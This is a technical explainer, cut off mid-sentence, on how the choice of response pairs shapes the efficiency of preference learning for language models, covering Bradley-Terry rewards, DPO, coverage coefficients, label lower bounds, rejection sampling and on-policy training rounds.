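# How the choice of response pairs affects the efficiency of preference learning in language models

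## How preference training works and where the choice of pairs enters

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A judge reads two responses to the same request and records which is better, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the better one. Developers usually apply it late, after the model has learned to predict text in general and to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. Much of the literature classifies it as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The choice of which two responses to show the judge matters because judgements take time and money, and the model learns far more from some comparisons than from others.

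Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. This request is the prompt, $x$. The chatbot might answer "Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap", or it might answer that cooking times vary with many factors. Each answer is a response, $y$, and the two together are a pair. The labeller, the person or program that judges them, picks the first. The chatbot could give either answer because a language model assigns a probability to every text it might produce, then generates an answer by drawing at random according to those probabilities. Viewed this way, the model is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training on the labeller's choice moves probability from the second response towards the first.

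### From choices to rewards

Labellers disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so the theory treats each choice as the toss of a biased coin. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number nobody observes, and that the first response wins with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

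Two responses with equal reward each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. These predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them. Comparisons can therefore measure differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, but not the absolute level.

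The standard pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, first fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to the recorded choices. This is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The fit is by maximum likelihood: one looks for the parameters $\phi$ under which the choices that labellers actually made were most probable. Write $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, and the loss to minimise is

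$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The pipeline then trains the policy to produce responses with high reward. Reward alone would make a poor target. The reward model is accurate only on texts resembling those it was fitted to, and a policy that chases its score may end up repeating one high-scoring answer. Developers therefore add a penalty for leaving a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. With the true reward in place of the fitted one, the objective is

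$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models have the same distribution over responses and grows as their distributions become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly $J$ penalises this divergence. $J$ is the true objective, which we would maximise directly if we could observe $r^*$.

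If the policy can represent any distribution at all, the maximum has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r^*(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. When $\beta = 1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7. When $\beta = 0.1$, the setting that Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, used in all their experiments, the same unit multiplies them by about 22,000.

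Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run this formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, far too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and Bradley-Terry uses only their difference. It cancels. So one can skip the separate reward model, put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and define the implicit reward

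$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises the same likelihood loss as before, with $r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. A response has positive implicit reward if the current model $\pi_\theta$ gives it more probability than the reference model does. Training normally starts from $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, where every implicit reward is zero and each response in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred.

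### The sampling distribution

The expectation in the loss is over pairs of responses, so someone has to choose $\mu(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$, the joint distribution of the two responses that a labeller sees. If both responses are drawn independently from one model $\pi$, then $\mu(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)$, but they can also come from different sources or depend on each other.

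The source of the response pairs varies widely. In the pipeline of Rafailov and colleagues, both responses come from the reference model. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of response pairs, contrasts this with popular datasets in which the two responses come from different models or different people, and are sometimes labeled simply by a ranking of the models. Companies have published little about how they choose pairs, and Feng and colleagues found only brief remarks. Anthropic's 2022 report mentions using responses from models at different stages of training, and Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 adds varying the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.

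With unlimited labels and a model class that contains $\pi^*$, minimising the loss leads to $\pi^*$ for any sampling distribution $\mu$ that gives every pair some probability. Over infinitely many labels for a single pair, the first response wins a fraction $\sigma(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2))$ of the time, and the loss on that pair is smallest when the implicit rewards predict exactly this fraction. The sampling distribution only sets how much weight each pair has in the total loss. Since $\pi^*$ minimises the loss on every pair at once, it also minimises the total, whatever the weights are.

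This argument depends on preferences following the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that the DPO solution is the same for every such $\mu$ if and only if they do. To see the "only if" half, note that if $\mu$ is concentrated almost entirely on one pair, the solution has to match the labellers' win rate on that pair. A solution that is the same for every $\mu$ must therefore match the win rates on all pairs, which means a single set of rewards explains them all. Now suppose three responses have circular preferences, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs are compared equally often, DPO rates the responses equally. If the first two are compared most often, DPO fits odds of nearly 4 to 1 in favour of the first over the second. More labels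 cannot settle which answer is right, because each is the correct fit to its own mixture of pairs. Chen and colleagues point out that real human judgements violate the consistency that Bradley-Terry requires, so the ideal case does not strictly hold even with unlimited resources.

The argument also fails if the data leave out some responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a high-reward response outside the support of the data. In real networks, this probability does change during training because all responses share the same parameters, but no term in the loss acts to increase it.

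### When labels, steps or capacity run short

Every real project has a finite number of labels, and then the weights in $\mu$ decide how precisely the labels pin down the parameters. Feng and colleagues give a formula for this that holds for any $\mu$. Assume that the truth is in the model class, with parameters $\theta^*$, and let $g$ be the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards at $\theta^*$. Leaving out an optional weighting of prompts, define

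$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\sigma(\Delta r^*)\,\sigma(-\Delta r^*)\; g\, g^\top\big], \qquad \Delta r^* = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2).$$

For a large number $n$ of labels, the covariance of the estimation error is at most a constant times $\Sigma^{-1}/n$, so the error is smaller in directions of parameter space where $\Sigma$ is larger. The first factor is the variance of the label. It peaks at 0.25 when the responses are equally good and falls to about 0.045 when their rewards differ by 3, which cuts the information from a label by more than four fifths if the second factor stays the same. The second factor depends on $g$, which is close to zero when any change of parameters shifts both rewards by almost the same amount. This is why comparing "Six minutes" with "6 minutes" gives almost no information, even though the two answers are equally good. A good pair has both an uncertain outcome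 and responses whose rewards depend on the parameters in different ways.

The choice of pairs can greatly change how many labels training needs. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study a simplified class of policies with a Bradley-Terry labeller. They prove that reaching an error $\varepsilon$ takes, in the worst case, at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels if every pair comes from the reference model, but only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if the pairs are drawn in large enough batches, each from the latest version of the model. They explain the difference by coverage, which measures how much pairs from one model reveal about the responses that the best policy would give.

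The choice of pairs also affects how many training steps are needed. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) assume that the exact gradient of the loss is available, so labels are not a constraint, and still find that $\mu$ changes the speed of learning. When pairs are drawn uniformly from all responses, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. With certain mixtures of sampling distributions, it shrinks quadratically, meaning each error is on the order of the square of the previous one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in a simplified model, where frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient and speed up learning.

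The third shortage, of model capacity, can send training in the wrong direction. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so its implicit rewards may be unable to match the true ones. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward function the model can express. Closeness is measured pair by pair and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, so changing these frequencies changes which function DPO finds.

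In their example, three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $1$, starting from $\theta = 0$. Raising the probability of the first response therefore always lowers that of the second, which is the best one. If nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, labellers keep preferring the first, DPO raises $\theta$ until $\beta\theta$ is close to 1, and the best response loses probability. With $\beta = 10$, the average true reward drops from 1 to about 0.97. This happens even with unlimited labels that are all faithful to the true rewards. Comparisons involving the second response push $\theta$ the other way, and if all three pairs are equally common, the policy improves. Training makes the policy worse once the pair of first and third appears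 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the others. The example is artificial and gives little indication of how often a large model would suffer this badly, but it shows that the choice of pairs can do harm even when clean labels are plentiful.

### Two gradients and the gap between them

Much of the theory of samplers compares the direction in which training moves the policy's parameters with the direction that would raise the true objective fastest. Feng and colleagues give explicit formulas for both. Let $\Delta$ denote the difference in a quantity between the two responses, so that $\Delta r_\theta = r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)$, and likewise for $\Delta r^*$.

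For the loss, fix a pair. Averaged over the labeller's randomness, its contribution is

$$-\,\sigma(\Delta r^*) \log \sigma(\Delta r_\theta) - \big(1-\sigma(\Delta r^*)\big) \log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta r_\theta)\big).$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, and that of $\log(1-\sigma(z))$ is $-\sigma(z)$. Differentiating with respect to $\Delta r_\theta$, most terms cancel and $\sigma(\Delta r_\theta) - \sigma(\Delta r^*)$ remains. The chain rule and an average over pairs then give

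$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(y_1,y_2)\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta r_\theta)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \Delta r_\theta\Big].$$

Training steps go against this gradient, so they widen the implicit reward gap where the policy underestimates the first response's win probability and narrow it where the policy overestimates it. A single label replaces the win probability $\sigma(\Delta r^*)$ with a 1 or a 0, which makes each step a noisy version of the average. The size of a one-label step is proportional to $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_l) - r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which is large when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

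For the true objective, note first that the KL penalty times $\beta$ is just the average implicit reward, so that $J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r^* - r_\theta]$. Differentiating an average over $\pi_\theta$ brings down a factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which equals $\nabla_\theta r_\theta / \beta$. The parameters also appear inside the average, through $-r_\theta$, but that contribution vanishes because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero under $\pi_\theta$ (probabilities always sum to one). What is left is

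$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r^* - r_\theta)\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta\big].$$

Since $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ has mean zero for each prompt, this is a covariance, and a covariance equals half the average product of differences between two independent draws. Hence

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{2\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\Delta r^* - \Delta r_\theta\big)\, \nabla_\theta \Delta r_\theta\Big].$$

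The formulas have the same shape and differ in two places, apart from a constant factor. The training gradient contains a difference of sigmoids where the true one contains a difference of rewards, and it averages over $\mu$ where the true one averages over pairs from the current model. Some values show how much the sigmoid distorts:

| True gap $\Delta r^*$ | Implicit gap $\Delta r_\theta$ | Difference of rewards | Difference of sigmoids | Ratio |
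|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.493 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.041 | 0.02 |

A constant ratio would rescale the step without changing its direction, but here the ratio falls by a factor of twelve from the first row to the last. Pairs with a wide gap that the policy has already half learned therefore hardly count in training, though they could still raise $J$ considerably, and the combined step departs from the direction of steepest ascent. Drawing both responses from the current model removes the mismatch in the average but not the one in the sigmoids. The PILAF sampler sets $\mu$ so that the two mismatches approximately cancel.

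Both gradients are zero when the implicit reward equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. In the ideal case, then, the mismatch changes the path training takes and the number of steps it needs, but not the solution it reaches.

### What efficiency can mean

Papers on samplers claim gains in efficiency, which can mean needing fewer labels, fewer training steps or less generated text. Theorists call the number of labels needed sample complexity, while convergence rates such as those of Shi and colleagues concern the number of training steps. A scheme can reduce one of these quantities by increasing another, so Feng and colleagues tabulate generation and annotation separately. For example, a method that generates eight responses and shows the labeller only two of them generates four times as much text per label as a method that generates two. The extra text may be worthwhile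 when the labellers are paid experts, but it may well not be when the labeller is a cheap automatic one.

Which expense is largest also depends on when the pairs are collected. In the simplest arrangement, used in the original DPO pipeline, developers collect one fixed dataset and use it for all of training. Kim and colleagues attribute the popularity of this arrangement to the cost and delay of human feedback. It often means reusing a public dataset, in which case whoever made the dataset determined $\mu$. In iterative collection, developers draw a batch of pairs, label it, train on it, and then draw the next batch with the updated model. Online collection repeats this cycle at every training step, so each update uses fresh pairs.

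These schedules are easy to confuse with the distinction between on-policy pairs, which come from the current model, and off-policy pairs, which come from any other. A fixed dataset from the reference model is on-policy at the first training step, when the two models are identical, and becomes more off-policy with each later step. An online scheme can deliberately use off-policy responses. Many authors also use "online" for methods that collect pairs in batches, though Kim and colleagues concede in a footnote that such methods are, strictly speaking, only partly online.

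Human labellers are too slow for the faster schedules. In the iterative experiment of Feng and colleagues, each round draws new responses for every prompt in a training set of 161,000. At one minute per pair, a single person would need about 2,700 hours to label one round. With online collection, training would have to stop at every step until the labels arrived. Most experiments therefore simulate the labeller with a trained reward model or another language model. Feng and colleagues used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which chose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and gave the training procedure only these choices. This setup is fast and repeatable. The experimenter also knows the true reward and can therefore measure $J$ directly, which is impossible with human labellers.

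A labeller that follows the Bradley-Terry model by construction cannot produce the circular preferences that make the DPO solution depend on $\mu$, so experiments that use one test samplers under one of the ideal conditions. When the reward model that labels the pairs also scores the finished policy, a high score means agreement with that reward model, which may or may not carry over to human readers. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that repeated training on signals from one automatic annotator can lead to overfitting. Feng and colleagues note that they had not tried real human labelling.

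## Both responses from the reference model

The simplest way to obtain pairs is to draw both responses from the reference model before training begins, as in the original DPO pipeline. This is convenient because labellers can do all their work in one batch, training never has to be paused for labelling, and the same labels can be used for any number of training runs. Developers who reuse a public dataset also don't have to generate the responses.

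The drawback is that labellers mostly see responses the reference model is likely to write. If a much better response exists but the model almost never gives it, only a tiny fraction of the labels will involve it.

### Coverage

Suppose the reference model has just two answers to the question about the soft-boiled egg. It gives "Cooking times vary" 99.9% of the time and "Six minutes in boiling water" 0.1% of the time. The true reward of the six-minute answer is higher by 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the six-minute answer by about 22,000, so it gives that answer 96% of the time. But only about two in 1,000 pairs from the reference model compare the two answers. In nearly all the others, the labeller reads "Cooking times vary" twice, and the choice carries no information. If we could draw pairs from the optimal policy, about 83 in 1,000 would compare the two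 answers.

Coverage turns this difference into a number. Kim and colleagues define it for linear softmax policies, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers that describe the response, its features, and $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. If the optimal policy belongs to this class, with weights $\theta^*$, then the true reward is $\beta\,\theta^{*\top}\phi$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the labels have to reveal $\theta^*$. How much they reveal depends on how much the features vary among a model's responses to the same prompt. The covariance of the features is

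$$\mathbb{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[(\phi - \bar\phi)(\phi - \bar\phi)^\top\big], \qquad \bar\phi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)].$$

If two independent draws from $\pi$ differ in their features by $\Delta\phi$, the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ is exactly $2\mathbb{V}(\pi)$. For these policies the gradient difference $g$ is $\beta\,\Delta\phi$, so $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ is the information matrix $\Sigma$ from the previous section, up to a constant and ignoring the label variance. The coverage coefficient compares two models:

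$$C_{\pi \to \pi'} = \inf\{C > 0 : \mathbb{V}(\pi') \preceq C\, \mathbb{V}(\pi)\}.$$

The inequality means that no weighted combination of features has a variance under $\pi'$ more than $C$ times its variance under $\pi$. A large coefficient means poor coverage. The egg example needs only one feature, which equals 1 for the six-minute answer and 0 for the other. Its variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the six-minute answer. This variance is 0.0415 under the optimal policy and 0.0010 under the reference model, so the coefficient is about 42, the same as the ratio of 83 useful pairs to 2.

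A cruder measure is the largest density ratio, $\max \pi'(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$, which is 957 in the example. Kim and colleagues prove that the coefficient never exceeds this ratio. The coefficient is much smaller here because the optimal policy nearly always gives the same answer, so its features hardly vary.

The coefficient can be small even when the density ratio is infinite, provided that responses share features. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use three responses with features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, $\beta = 1$, and the reference model gives each response a third of the time, but the dataset compares only the first two. With enough labels, DPO learns that the second response is better than the first by 1. Since rewards are linear in the features, the third must be better than the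 second by 1 as well. DPO therefore lowers the first response from 33% to 9% and the second to 24%, and raises the third to 67%, although it never appears in the data. If the data contain the first two responses equally often, the coverage coefficient is only 1.7. Song and colleagues use this kind of extrapolation to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the winners and the losers it trains on.

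### A lower bound on the number of labels

Poor coverage multiplies the number of labels that a learner needs. Kim and colleagues consider a learner that has $n$ labelled pairs from the reference model and must estimate $\theta^*$. They ask how well the best possible learner does on the hardest $\theta^*$, and prove that its expected error, summed over the weights, is at least on the order of

$$d\,\sqrt{C/n}.$$

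Here $C$ is the worst coefficient of any policy whose weights lie within a distance $R$ of $\theta^*$, where $R$ also limits how far the optimal policy can be from the reference model. Leaving aside the dependence on $d$, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ is usual for noisy data and means that halving the error takes four times as many labels. The factor $C$ comes from coverage. The bound applies to every method that learns from such labels, including one that fits a separate reward model, so a better loss function cannot avoid it.

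The proof uses a hard case with a single prompt, one common response and $d$ rare ones. With $d = 10$ and $R = 10$, the reference model gives the common response 99.88% of the time and the ten rare ones share the remaining 0.12%, so only about one pair in 400 includes a rare response. The optimal policy gives all eleven responses almost equally often. Half of the rare responses have their weight raised by a small amount $\tau$ and the other half have it lowered by $\tau$, and the learner has to find out which are which.

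The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with $d$, even among patterns that all differ from each other in a fixed share of places. Comparing the common response with itself gives no information about which pattern is correct. If rare responses make up a share $s$ of the reference model's output, $n$ labels contain at most about $n s \tau^2$ units of information about the pattern, while the learner needs on the order of $d$. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a learner with less than that picks the wrong pattern at least half the time. The learner therefore cannot reliably detect shifts smaller than about $\sqrt{d/(ns)}$, and picking the wrong pattern causes an error of that size in a fixed share of the $d$ weights. Since $C$ is on the order of $d/s$ here, the total error is on the order of $d\sqrt{C/n}$.

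The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry labels, linear softmax policies with fixed features, and an optimal policy that belongs to this class. The $C/\varepsilon^2$ statement also assumes that $d$ grows at most polynomially with $R$, and that $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which keeps the true rewards bounded. A neural network's features change during training, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that on some problems no learner can avoid the factor $C$, but it does not establish whether fine-tuning a real chatbot is one of them, and it gives no value of $C$ for any real model. A reference model that already answers well may have good coverage.

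If a dataset comes from another model, that model's coverage replaces the reference model's in the bound. Drawing later batches from the updated model shrinks the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term by removing its factor of $C$, but still requires about $C$ labels at the start.

### What the DPO loss leaves free

Poor coverage can also harm DPO when labels are plentiful. Song and colleagues compare DPO with what they call online RLHF, the standard pipeline with a separate reward model. Both methods start from the same fixed set of labelled pairs. Without collecting new labels, online RLHF generates fresh responses throughout training and computes the KL penalty on them. DPO generates no responses during training, so it doesn't measure how much probability it moves to responses outside the dataset.

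Their counterexample has three responses. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose the reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The first two both have true reward 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. A policy could then give each of the first two about 45.2% of the time and the third about 9.5%. Its implicit rewards for the first two are both about $-0.01$, which is nearly right, and their difference is exactly right, so its DPO loss is as low as possible. But the policy sometimes gives a response that the reference model never gives, so its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite and $J = -\infty$. A policy can therefore fit the data almost perfectly and still do as badly as possible on the true objective.

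Song and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the shortfall in $J$. For DPO, the shortfall is at most on the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is the largest density ratio between any policy and the reference model. For online RLHF, the same formula holds with the reward model's error, and the largest ratio is taken only over policies within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference model, because a bounded reward model cannot move the policy further than that. Here $R'$ is the largest absolute reward that the reward model can output. Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for online RLHF.

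It is less clear how much this separation matters in practice. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability. If the reference model in the example gave the third response with probability $10^{-50}$ instead of never, the penalty would be about 1.1 units of reward, which is bad but finite. $C_{\text{glo}}$ is then finite too, but it is one divided by the probability of the least likely text, which is far too large for the guarantee to be useful. The local ratio can also be enormous. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20, which allows a policy to always give a response that has a probability of one in 485 million under the reference model. The separation also depends on the bound $R'$, and Song and colleagues concede that an unbounded reward model would fail in the same way as DPO. Assuming a bound seems fair, since developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

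The analysis led to a method called HyPO, which trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the current model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO raised the win rate as judged by GPT-4 from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49. Some of the damage from a fixed dataset can therefore be undone without new labels. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method for online RLHF, still did better than HyPO, and the paper suggests that its theory may not explain all of PPO's advantage.

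### Filtering the reference model's responses

A different remedy keeps the reference model as the source but discards most of what it writes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, fit a reward model $\hat r$ to existing human labels and use it to filter responses so that the survivors look like draws from the estimated optimal policy. The sampler draws $y$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and accepts it with probability

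$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any available response. Accepted responses then occur in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, which is the closed form of the optimal policy with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%, their estimated rewards are 2, 1.5 and 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The sampler always accepts the first response, and accepts the second 37% of the time and the third 14% of the time. The three then make up 34%, 38% and 28% of accepted responses. The sampler accepts 29% of draws, which is one divided by the largest density ratio, $0.34/0.10$.

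This last relation holds in general, and it shows how far filtering can make up for poor coverage. In the egg example, the sampler would accept only one draw in 957. Filtering spares the labeller uninformative pairs, but the model still has to generate the text that is discarded. Liu and colleagues limited this generation to 64 candidates per prompt, taking $r_{\max}$ from the candidates not yet accepted, and kept eight. A response of probability 0.1% has only a 6% chance of appearing among 64 candidates, so the filter usually can't select it.

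As $\beta$ grows, the sampler accepts nearly every response, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it keeps only the top scorers. In most RLHF papers, "rejection sampling" means keeping the top scorers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this one of the most widely used but least documented methods in the field, and says that the model is usually then trained to imitate the best responses, without using pairs.

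Liu and colleagues instead paired the accepted responses, used the reward model to label the pairs, and trained on them. The table gives their results with the DPO loss. The AI judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, compared each system's output with the target text from the fine-tuning data. Human raters chose the best of the three systems' outputs.

| Source of pairs | Labeller | Summaries: AI judge | Summaries: human raters | Dialogue: AI judge | Dialogue: human raters |
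|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset from other models | People | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Reference model | Reward model | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Reference model, filtered | Reward model | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

Filtering helped in all four columns. The large jump in dialogue between the first two rows is harder to interpret, because the source of the responses and the labeller changed together. On summaries, human raters preferred the system trained on the existing dataset to the one trained on unfiltered responses, while the AI judge ranked them the other way round. It is also uncertain whether the exact acceptance rule matters, since training on all 64 candidates, paired in a tournament where winners meet winners, reached 71.1% on summaries, nearly as high as with the filter. The results date from 2023 and come from models that are small by today's standards.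 The reward model used for both filtering and labelling matched human choices on only about 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs.

Liu and colleagues overstate the theoretical case for the method when they write that maximum likelihood estimation of the optimal policy requires pairs drawn from that policy. Under Bradley-Terry, any $\mu$ that gives every pair some probability leads to $\pi^*$ with enough data. Coverage still matters because pairs that resemble the optimal policy's own can make the estimate more precise for the responses that policy makes likely, but a valid estimate doesn't require such pairs.

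### Whether DPO can learn rare responses

Some papers go further and claim that DPO cannot learn a response that the reference model rarely or never gives, even if the response is in the dataset. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hallucination in models that read images, calls learning such a response "mathematically impossible". It gives two informal arguments about what happens as the winner's probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ goes to zero. The first is that the KL penalty becomes infinite and confines the trained policy to responses the reference model can give. The second is that the winner's implicit reward becomes infinite, so the weight $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_l) - r_\theta(x,y_w))$ in the DPO gradient vanishes.

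The KL argument is correct for responses with reference probability exactly zero, which the optimal policy never gives either, but it does not hold for responses that are merely rare. If a response has reference probability one in a million and a reward higher than the alternatives by 2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies its odds by 485 million and gives it 99.8% of the time. The KL penalty is also part of the true objective, whereas the counterexample of Song and colleagues shows that a policy can minimise the DPO loss and still give responses that the reference model never gives.

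Training normally starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the weight is ½ however rare the response, whereas the gradient argument holds $\pi_\theta$ fixed while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ shrinks. Suppose training has raised the winner's probability from one in a million to one in ten and left the loser's unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the winner's implicit reward is 1.15, and the weight is still 0.24. The weight approaches zero only when the policy already favours the winner strongly. In the simplest case, where each response has its own parameter and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter, the rest of the gradient does not depend on the probabilities either. A rare winner needs more training than a common one because its parameter has to change more, but its rarity does not make the gradient vanish.

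Pairs drawn from the reference model seldom include the best response, so DPO has to reach it by extrapolation. Song and colleagues tested this in two simulations, each with 10,000 labelled pairs. In the first, 100 responses were described by the same 16 features, and the pairs covered only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Under both DPO and online RLHF, the probability of the best response rose during training while that of the preferred responses in the data fell. In the second, 500 responses had no features in common, and the pairs covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the labels contained no information about the rewards of those responses, which were drawn at random between −10 and 10.

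## Both responses from the current model

As training raises the probability of good responses, the model begins to give answers that the reference model almost never gave. On-policy sampling takes advantage of this by drawing both responses from the current model, so that $\mu(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)$. In the version of DPO that Kim and colleagues analyse, each round has four steps:

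1. The current model writes two independent responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A labeller picks the better response in each pair.
3. Training finds the policy that minimises the DPO loss on this batch alone.
4. That policy becomes the current model and writes the next batch.

In the egg example, about two in 1,000 pairs from the reference model contain both answers. The optimal policy adds 10 to the log-odds of the six-minute answer. If the first round adds 5, the model gives this answer 13% of the time, and about 225 in 1,000 pairs in the next batch contain both answers. The same number of labels then provides more than 100 times as much information about which answer is better.

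The loss keeps the original reference model in every round. If the reference were instead the previous round's model, each round would add the full reward again. After $K$ perfectly solved rounds, the policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(K r^*/\beta)$, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$. With enough rounds, the policy would give only the response with the highest reward. Kim and colleagues make this criticism of REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward instead of choices. In their test, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a corrected version was still improving.

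Collecting pairs in rounds is older than DPO. Anthropic did this for its 2022 assistant and Meta did it for Llama 2, both using a separate reward model. In 2024, Shangmin Guo and colleagues applied the idea to DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, using another language model to label the pairs.

### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh pairs with what they call the coverage improvement principle. For the linear softmax policies of the previous section, let $r_k$ be a guaranteed upper bound on the distance between the current weights and the optimal weights $\theta^*$. This bound starts at $R$, the radius of the set of allowed weights. Let $C(r)$ be the factor $C$ from the offline lower bound, but taken over policies within $r$ of $\theta^*$ instead of $R$. As $r$ shrinks, the policies with the worst coverage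 are excluded, and $C(r)$ falls towards 1.

By the definition of coverage, the feature covariance of the current policy is at least $\mathbb{V}(\pi^*)/C(r_k)$. The squared error after $n$ new labels is therefore at most on the order of $C(r_k)/n$. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the full statement is

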